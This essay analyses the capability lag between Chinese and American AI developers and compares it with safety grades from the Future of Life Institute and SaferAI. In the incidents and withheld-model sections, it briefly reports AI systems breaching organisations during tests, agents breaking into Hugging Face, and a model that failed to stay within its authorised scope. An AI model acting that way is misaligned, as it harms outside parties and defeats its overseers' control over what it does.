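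Some of the remaining difference arises because the frontier rises in steps. On 28 May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points and GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4. The best American score had jumped from about 150 to 153.5 with Gemini 3 Pro, so under the strict rule American developers reached 151.6 on 18 November 2025, which gives a lag of 6.3 months. If the frontier had risen smoothly, it would have passed 151.6 some weeks earlier, and the lag would be longer.

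Epoch AI had earlier estimated that open-weight models were only three months behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025, compared with seven months for Chinese models. A different rule for ties may explain some of the difference. The open-weight group also included Meta's Llama models, so the open-weight and Chinese categories overlapped less then than they do now.

Epoch AI warns that the 2026 estimate may understate the lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and American developers don't always release their best models.

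### Percentages that look like a tie

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 called the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead. That percentage is a lead of 39 points in Arena's text ranking divided by the Chinese model's score:

39 / 1,464 ≈ 2.7%

Arena's scale has no natural zero, so a percentage lead in Arena scores has no meaning. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points lower, the two models would have 503 and 464 points, and the same lead would be 8.4%. If it had started 1,000 points higher, the lead would be 1.6%. In each case users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

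The 56% shows that people who use chatbots for everyday questions find the best Chinese and American models nearly equally good. The gap was also 39 points in late November 2026, so it had not changed by this measure, which is slow to reflect progress at the frontier.

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, and Anthropic's model had scored 83.4. LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100, so the percentage gap has a fixed zero, but it still depends on how hard the questions are. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek's model made about 14% more mistakes than Anthropic's.

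Gaps like this shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the follower isn't catching up in ability. Suppose the leader scores 50% on a benchmark and the follower 40%, a gap of 20% relative to the leader's score. Under the ECI's formula, if both improve equally until the leader scores 90%, the follower scores about 86%, and the gap is less than 5%. This effect could explain part of the fall from 15% to 3%.

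Harder tests make the gap look larger. On the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American model scored 65, so the Chinese model was 28% behind. Neither the 3% gap nor the 28% gap measures how long China would need to catch up.

### Government tests of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2

The American government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months, with V4 close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

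CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and weighted the fields equally. Its statistical model resembles the ECI's but gives every task the same slope. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

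The size of the gap varies enormously between the tests, as a selection of them shows.

| Benchmark | Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
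| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the first two tests and far worse on the last three. A simple explanation is that the easier tests leave the best models little room to pull ahead. Another is that DeepSeek prepared its model for the familiar public tests, since developers can't easily train for PortBench or the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But that wouldn't explain why DeepSeek V4 also trailed on CTF-Archive, which is public.

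The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Outsiders also can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI built. To guard against bias, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, ran DeepSeek V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond. The three models also rank in the same order on PortBench as on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which come from the independent ARC Prize Foundation. These are good reasons to believe that DeepSeek V4 was well behind, though weighting the five fields differently might have given a lag of six or ten months.

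The Decoder also objected that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding steady. Both trends are consistent with an eight-month lag in April.

CAISI's next estimate of the gap was two months shorter. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Z.ai's June model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. This doesn't clearly show that China was catching up. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than DeepSeek V4, and the two models' scores in science and mathematics were almost the same. CAISI also reported no abstract reasoning results for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 was weak in that area, so the omission could account for part of the two-month difference.

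On cybersecurity alone, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Claude Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own tests and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 matched one released five months before it. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so DeepSeek V4 must have been more than seven months behind the frontier on these attacks.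 AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

AISI warns against applying its estimate to other skills. It also doesn't expect the shorter lag to predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

### Kimi K3 and the autumn of 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios covered it under the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). For months, American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the lead was six to 12 months. According to The Decoder, K3 debuted in first place in Arena's front-end ranking with 1,679 points, 48 more than Claude Fable 5. At that margin, users should prefer K3's web pages to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, however, K3 solved about 39% of the problems, while some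 OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated K3's lag from two indices. K3 had no official ECI score yet, so scaling01 calculated one from early results and got 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. This was between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Counting from those dates gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

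The same post also fits a straight line to each country's record-setting models and measures a gap of 6.1 months between the lines. This method depends less on when a particular model came out, but a straight line can hide a real change of pace.

Zvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's unofficial score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, so the reason the trend-line lag was longer than the step-based lag must be on the American side. A trend line through record-setting American models rises every day, while the actual record stays flat until the next release. The American trend line therefore reached K3's level several weeks before an American model did. For this reason, step-based lags tend to be short on the day of a Chinese release and then grow toward the trend-line lag over the following weeks.

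In Epoch AI's table of 1 September, K3 scored 157.3 points, more than scaling01 had estimated, but Claude Fable 5's score had also risen, from about 160 to 162.5. The American lead was therefore 5.2 points, or about four and a half months at the frontier's average rate of improvement. This lead was smaller than the 8 points by which open-weight models had trailed in early 2026, and it was due entirely to Anthropic and OpenAI.

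On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found a much shorter lag for K3, estimated at 1.2 to 1.6 months from steps and 2.9 months from trend lines. scaling01 attributes this to the index's hand-set weights, which gave 58% of the total to agent work and short coding problems. K3 was strong at both, and its weakness in hard mathematics had little effect on its score.

By late November, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the same index, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. The index had moved to harder tests since July, so the two gaps aren't comparable. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, also beat K3.1 Pro on the new version, so the best Chinese model was at least twelve weeks behind.

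Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI report that put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and a September estimate by Mozilla that put open-weight models three to six months behind. The article's own figure of nine months is a forecast that depends on American restrictions slowing Chinese developers further.

The British and American institutes tested K3 together, but only on cybersecurity. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and an average of 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months. K3 was clearly better than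 GLM-5.2 but far behind the American models, although its place in the front-end ranking might suggest it was level with them.

### How long the follower needs to catch up

All of these lags measure how long ago American developers reached the level Chinese developers are at now. A forward-looking lag is the time Chinese developers will need to reach the current American level. The two are equal only if both countries improve at the same pace.

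Scaling01 estimated the forward lag for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which went to selected organisations in April 2026 and would have an ECI score of about 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. Moonshot and Z.ai would each reach it in nine months if they continued on their own steeper trends, and the 90% ranges for the two companies run from about six and a half to twelve and a half months. These estimates are extrapolated from a handful of models and use Scaling01's own score for Mythos.

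The distinction matters for proposals to slow AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects will pull ahead. The forward lag fits his argument better, because it estimates how long China would need to catch up if American models stopped improving. Even that estimate may be too short, since Chinese developers would no longer have new American models to learn from.

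In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian also notes that Chinese models had trailed in evaluations throughout the previous year, while commentators kept describing China as catching up. Both can be true, because a follower can be months behind and still gaining.

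### Which estimates conflict

The table lists the main estimates in months.

| Source | Chinese or open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model each day, 2023–2025 | General capability | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model each day, January–May 2026 | General capability | 4 (6 under the strict rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, some tests private | 8 |
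| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall capability | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 (trend lines: 6.1) |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 (trend lines: 2.9) |

DeepSeek and CAISI contradict each other. They tested the same model in the same spring, but DeepSeek put it two months behind and CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI's figure is more credible because it is based partly on tests that DeepSeek didn't select and couldn't prepare for.

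The two estimates for Kimi K3 also conflict if both indices are meant to measure general capability. Someone choosing a model for office work or short programming tasks could reasonably rely on the shorter lag. The ECI is the better guide to who leads the frontier because it gives more credit for tests that only the strongest models can do. The Artificial Analysis index moved closer to the ECI when it adopted harder tests.

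Most of the other estimates are compatible, even though they differ. The eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 and the four-month lag for GLM-5.2's hacking skills are for different models and different abilities. Epoch AI's estimates of four and six months use the same dataset but treat ties differently. Stanford's 2.7% isn't a time lag, and users can find two models almost equally pleasant even when one is half a year behind on difficult work.

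Nearly all of the evidence on general capability in mid-2026 is consistent with Chinese developers being four to eight months behind American ones. The sources disagree more about whether the gap is closing. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese developers overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI.

### Computing budgets

Whether the gap lasts depends partly on computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. The comparison leaves out Alibaba, which has its own cloud business and probably a much larger budget than MiniMax or Z.ai.

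Estimates for single models show the same pattern. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of the computing used to train GPT-5 is about 16 times its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's best model of 2025. But more computing doesn't guarantee a better model. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used over a hundred times as much computing to train Grok 4 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4's ECI score is only 2.4 points higher.

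A developer with a tenth of its American competitors' computing power can keep up only by using that power far more efficiently. It could invent better methods, but American developers have more computing power for experiments and pay more for researchers. If it copies American methods instead, it still has to train its own model. If training takes three months, a developer that copies stays at least three months behind, even if it understands every new technique on the day of release.

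The most promising shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens that way, and developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models using about four billion tokens. In an essay, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold, and says the evidence is patchy. Distillation also doesn't help a developer match a model that a competitor keeps private.

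This would explain why Chinese developers have stayed several months behind for so long. The essay, published in April 2026, predicted that the gap probably wouldn't narrow much within two or three years. Kimi K3 came out three months later and brought the best open-weight model to within about 5 points of the frontier, so the gap can evidently shift by a few months without a change in budgets.

Since then, Chinese developers have found it harder to get computing power. According to Tom's Hardware, the American government has tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Anthropic has also strengthened its defences against distillation, and such measures are reportedly affecting DeepSeek.

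If these restrictions work, the lag should start to grow in 2027, as models trained with less computing power reach the market. China could offset the restrictions by smuggling chips, renting them elsewhere or making better ones. According to Epoch AI's essay, the gap could also widen even if budgets stay in proportion, because the developers with the most computing power can run more copies of the best models to speed up their own research.

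## Whether the less cautious developers lead, measure by measure

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine developers on how carefully they handle risk. The index includes every developer that appears often in the leadership rankings except Moonshot, so the comparisons below leave Moonshot out.

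### How the Future of Life Institute grades developers

FLI collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sorted them into six domains:

- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and outsiders' access to a model before release.
- Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks are the documents in which developers set out how they will detect and handle severe risks.
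- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers company structure and the protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers openness about models and incidents, and a company's stance on regulation.

The evidence came from public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Beijing professor Yi Zeng, read the evidence in the fields they know and gave each developer a letter grade in each domain. They decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI converted the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, then averaged them across reviewers and domains.

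| Developer | Score | Grade | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
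| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

Some developers narrowly missed a higher letter grade. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Z.ai and Alibaba are 0.01 apart, which is too little to rank one above the other. FLI keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error.

The same three developers were at the top of the previous edition, from December 2025. Below them, Meta has since risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh.

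### Objections to the grades

FLI acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Five developers answered its survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Z.ai), and they have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's score directly, because taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators. xAI had answered before but didn't this time, which may explain part of its fall.

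Mistral, the French developer in last place, told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes open-weight models. Once people can download a model, its developer can't stop them from training the safeguards away, and one indicator grades protection against that. Mistral's objection is fair if the grade is meant to measure how carefully a company works, but weaker if it is meant to measure the risk to everyone else. Either way, the objection applies to only part of the grade, because a developer of open-weight models can still publish a safety framework, test for dangerous capabilities and protect whistleblowers. Mistral got an F in all three domains.

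Chinese developers could raise a similar complaint, since the index is based mainly on voluntary documents and Chinese companies are governed more by regulation. FLI gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to correct for this. FLI attributes most of the scores of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to that regulation rather than their own safety efforts, so their grades would presumably be even lower without the correction.

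FLI also has its own position in the debate about AI. Developers get credit on one indicator for endorsing a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. A developer could be careful without wanting such a ban. But this is one of ten indicators in its domain, so it can't explain a gap as large as the one between Anthropic and xAI.

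eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model behaves in use. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker that looks at behaviour more directly. It reports that leading models differ widely in how they behave as agents and that open-weight models did worst. The open-weight result fits the low grades for Mistral and the Chinese developers.

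### A rating of published policies alone

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, rates only the safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a vague one ("we may consider").

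Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Meta got 21%, Google 20% and xAI 16%. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral had no framework to score. The order of the five developers that both organisations rated matches FLI's, except that Meta and Google are swapped.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the swap to what each company had written down. Meta described concrete scenarios in which its models could cause a catastrophe and gave more detail on monitoring after release, while Google relied more on phrases that left it discretion. AI Lab Watch, a third rating, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. Broader ratings like this also count factors such as safety research and the documentation published with each model, where Google is evidently stronger.

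The agreement between SaferAI and FLI is weaker evidence than it looks, because FLI took its indicators for the framework domain from SaferAI. SaferAI's result is also out of date for Anthropic, the top-scoring company. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a version that no longer commits the company to pausing on its own. If that change lowered Anthropic's score by two percentage points, OpenAI would now be first.

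### Three meanings of "reckless"

People who call a developer reckless may mean that its published policies are weak, that it releases models with little testing or documentation, or that its products have done harm. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In SaferAI's comparison, only Meta scored higher than xAI for the detail of the risk scenarios in its framework. Yet xAI released its model Grok 4 without the model card (a document describing a model's tests and limits) that it had committed to publish. Stelling and colleagues add that an early draft of xAI's framework set specific capability limits. Grok 4 exceeded the draft limits for cyberattacks, and the final version left the limits out.

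The three domain columns in the table above correspond roughly to the three meanings. xAI is ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba on policies and testing but behind both on harms, because of reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. Meta is fourth on both policies and testing but is also behind Z.ai and Alibaba on harms. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury verdict against it over children's safety.

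OpenAI narrowly leads that domain, and the reviewers considered its testing the broadest. But it told FLI that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. None of the nine developers ran controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

Anthropic's retreat from its pledge to pause counts against it on policies but has no direct bearing on the other two meanings. On incidents, FLI's reviewers criticised a reported link between Anthropic's models and an American strike on a school in Iran, and in July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots, and METR reported that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July. The July cases came after the index's cut-off, so the grades don't include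 them.

A raw count of incidents is a poor measure of how careful a developer is. The leading developers would look worst by this measure, but the count depends partly on how many users a developer has. If two developers are equally careful and one has ten times as many users, it should expect about ten times as many incidents. Ranking by incident count would therefore tend to make popular developers look reckless even if they were as careful as the others. The count also depends on whether anyone notices and reports the incidents. Some reviewers noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which could mean that there was none or that nobody had heard of it.

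The "current harms" domain is less vulnerable to this problem because it combines incidents with benchmark results that don't depend on the number of users.

### The claim, measure by measure

The next table compares the leader on each measure with the developers behind it that FLI has graded. A row counts against the claim that less cautious developers lead if the leader's safety score is higher than that of every follower listed, and supports the claim if it is lower than all of theirs. Any other row counts as a tie. Where a measure compares countries, each country's score is the average for its developers that FLI graded.

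| Measure | Leader | Followers | The claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, 1 September 2026 | Anthropic (C+, 2.66) | OpenAI (C, 2.28), Google (C, 2.01) | Opposes |
| Days with the ECI record since March 2023 | OpenAI (C, 2.28) | Anthropic (C+, 2.66), Google (C, 2.01) | Tie |
| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | Anthropic (C+, 2.66) | OpenAI (C, 2.28), Google (C, 2.01) | Opposes |
| Arena text ranking, late November 2026 | Google (C, 2.01) | Meta (D+, 1.32), Anthropic (C+, 2.66) | Tie |
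| Arena front-end and agent rankings | Anthropic (C+, 2.66) | Google (C, 2.01), OpenAI (C, 2.28) | Opposes |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | Anthropic (C+, 2.66) | OpenAI (C, 2.28) | Opposes |
| API spending, Menlo's 2026 estimate | Anthropic (C+, 2.66) | OpenAI (C, 2.28), Google (C, 2.01) | Opposes |
| Large companies' spending, Andreessen Horowitz's survey | OpenAI (C, 2.28) | Anthropic (C+, 2.66), Google (C, 2.01) | Tie |
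| American businesses paying for AI, Ramp | Anthropic (C+, 2.66) | OpenAI (C, 2.28), xAI (F, 0.65) | Opposes |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Often Chinese developers (average 0.74) | American developers (average 1.78) | Supports |
| Weekly users | OpenAI (C, 2.28) | No comparable counts | No verdict |
| Downloads of open-weight models, 2026 | Alibaba (D-, 0.87) | Google (C, 2.01), Meta (D+, 1.32) | Supports |
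| Lag between countries | American developers (average 1.78) | Chinese developers (average 0.74) | Opposes |

Seven rows are evidence against the claim and two are evidence for it, but the rows aren't all independent. Anthropic leads in six of the seven, and its revenue, API share and share of paying businesses partly count the same sales, so all three would change if it lost its customers to OpenAI.

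In the rows that support the claim, developers do better if they charge low prices or offer free downloads. Alibaba's lead in downloads is also partly a result of comparing open models with closed ones, since closed models such as Anthropic's have no downloads. Publishing weights also lowers a developer's grade on the safeguards indicator. Low grades would therefore go with many downloads to some extent even if open and closed developers took equal care in everything else.

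Of the measures on which all the closed models compete, Arena's text ranking comes closest to supporting the claim. Meta, with a safety grade of D+, ranks above every Anthropic and OpenAI model. But Google, with a C, ranks above Meta, and Anthropic is right behind Meta. The verdict for this row depends on whose safety ratings are used. SaferAI scores Google one percentage point below Meta and well below Anthropic, so under its ratings the least cautious of the three would lead and the row would support the claim.

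The country averages also hide differences between developers. xAI's score of 0.65 is lower than Z.ai's and Alibaba's, so American developers aren't necessarily more careful than Chinese ones.

### How closely the two orders agree

Looking only at the top of each ranking wastes information about everyone else. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole order. It is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

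where *n* is the number of developers, *d* is the difference between a developer's two ranks, and Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences. It equals 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If less cautious developers lead, it should be negative.

Seven developers have both a safety grade and a score in Epoch AI's table of 1 September. DeepSeek and Meta tie for sixth place on the ECI, so each gets a rank of 6.5.

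| Developer | Safety rank | ECI rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 6.5 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The squares add up to 8.5, so

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × 8.5 / (7 × 48) = 1 − 51/336 ≈ 0.85

More capable developers tended to have better grades. The correlation is significant at the 5% level, which with seven developers requires a size above about 0.79. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation that strong less than 5% of the time.

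Menlo's estimates of API spending allow a second comparison of seven developers, with Z.ai in place of xAI. By spending, the order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meta and Alibaba. The squared differences add up to 14, and

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × 14 / 336 = 0.75

The correlation narrowly misses the threshold, but Menlo's figure for Meta covers only its open-weight Llama models. If the closed Muse models brought in just another third of a percent of companies' spending, Meta would move from sixth place to fourth and the correlation would rise to 0.89, which would meet the threshold.

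Less of the order is known for the other measures. OpenAI's best model is outside the top 15 of Arena's text ranking and could be above or below Alibaba's, so the result is a range.

| Measure | Developers compared | Correlation | Without Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 7 | 0.85 | 0.90 (5 developers) |
| API spending, Menlo | 7 | 0.75 | 1.00 (4 developers) |
| Arena front-end ranking | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 (4 developers) |
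| Arena text ranking | 5 | −0.10 to 0.20 | −0.60 (4 developers) |
| Downloads, counting Anthropic as zero | 4 | −0.80 | −0.50 (3 developers) |

The agreement isn't only a difference between countries, at least for capability, where leaving out the Chinese developers raises the correlation slightly, to 0.90. All the figures in the last column are weak evidence, though, because with five developers only a perfect match is significant at the 5% level, and with four or fewer not even a perfect match is. The −0.60 for Arena's text ranking fits the claim, since Google and Meta rank above Anthropic and OpenAI, but four developers in random order would give a result that low about one time in five.

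The 0.85 correlation is less solid than the significance test suggests, because the test treats both rankings as certain, and the ECI scores from third place down are too close to rank with confidence. Reordering the five graded developers from third place down in every possible way gives correlations from 0.29 to 1.00. All of these are positive, so none supports the claim that less cautious developers lead, but the correlation could easily lose its significance.

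The grades also change over time. With FLI's ranking from December 2025, when xAI was fourth and Alibaba last, the same ECI order gives 0.77. The most robust finding is that the two developers with the best grades were also the two most capable. If grades and capability were unrelated, the same two of the seven developers would lead both rankings one time in 21.

Repeating the calculation for each of the three meanings of "reckless", with FLI's domain grades instead of its overall score, gives correlations with the ECI order of 0.81 for published policies, 0.73 for testing and 0.88 for current harms. Under all three meanings, the less cautious developers tend to be less capable.

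FLI chose which companies to grade partly by their rank on Arena, so these findings may not apply to developers far behind the frontier, which are missing from the sample. Those developers might have been careless and still failed to keep up, or they might have refused to race out of caution. A sample of leaders can't show which.

### When caution lowers a rank

Most rankings cover only models that the public can use, which can lower a cautious developer's rank. Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. When Google took first place on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of October, OpenAI's entry was still the original Astra, two points behind. If GPT-6.1 was three points better than the original, OpenAI would have kept first place by releasing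 it.

Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so the public can't vote for it on Arena. The company held back the first Mythos because that model could expose software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV.

Safeguards can lower a public model's score too. Anthropic's Fable models, for example, refuse some requests and pass them to an older fallback model. Suppose a model would get 60% of a test's questions right if it answered them all, but it refuses 9%, the share that Fable 5 refused on Humanity's Last Exam. If the refused questions are as hard as the rest, counting refusals as failures lowers the score to 0.91 × 60% = 54.6%. If a fallback model gets 40% of the refused questions right, the score rises to 58.2%, still below the original 60%.

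In all three cases the cautious choice makes the developer look weaker than it is, which biases the comparison towards the claim that less cautious developers lead. Anthropic ranks first on the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index even with its most restricted models left out, so its position is somewhat stronger evidence against the claim than the ranking alone suggests. The bias also makes Meta's place above OpenAI on Arena weaker evidence for the claim.

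However, a model can be missing for reasons other than caution. FLI notes that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release in June. Anthropic was also short of computing power, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep an expensive model from the public.

A withheld model may still help its developer. Staff can use it to write code and run experiments, which may improve the next public model. The developer then gives up votes and revenue for a while without losing much ground in research, and it may regain its rank a few months later. In that case, the bias in the public rankings matters more to predicting who will build the most powerful system than what the developer loses by withholding. Internal use has its own risks, as OpenAI's delayed outside testing shows, so a developer that keeps a model from the public isn't necessarily being careful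 with it.

### Relative and absolute caution

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the grades, so it doesn't show how good they are. If FLI halved every score, Anthropic would have a D+ and the correlation with the ECI would still be 0.85. The actual grades are low. Anthropic's C+ is the best of the nine, and it got a D+ for existential safety. Reviewers called one of its plans for reducing the risk sensible but "entirely inadequate", and they found no explicit strategy at any of the top three developers.

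SaferAI's scores are also low in absolute terms. Anthropic scored 34%, and a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score only 51%. Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field, because their standard comes from industries with decades of practice.

Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, objects to the contrast between Anthropic's first place and the reported use of its technology in the strike on the Iranian school. Both can be true, because ranking first of nine companies means that the reviewers rated the other eight lower, and doesn't clear a company of a particular charge. Likewise, in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the more careful team wins, but its AI may still cause a disaster.

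The ranking can also stay the same while every developer becomes less careful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Several of their frameworks now let a company relax its rules if competitors don't follow similar ones. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined the whole industry's frameworks, yet Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework. Russell said in the institute's announcement that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

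Between December 2025 and July 2026, the overall grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell and only Meta's rose. Part of the decline may come from the two indicators FLI added in between, on incidents and military use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers had already become less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before.
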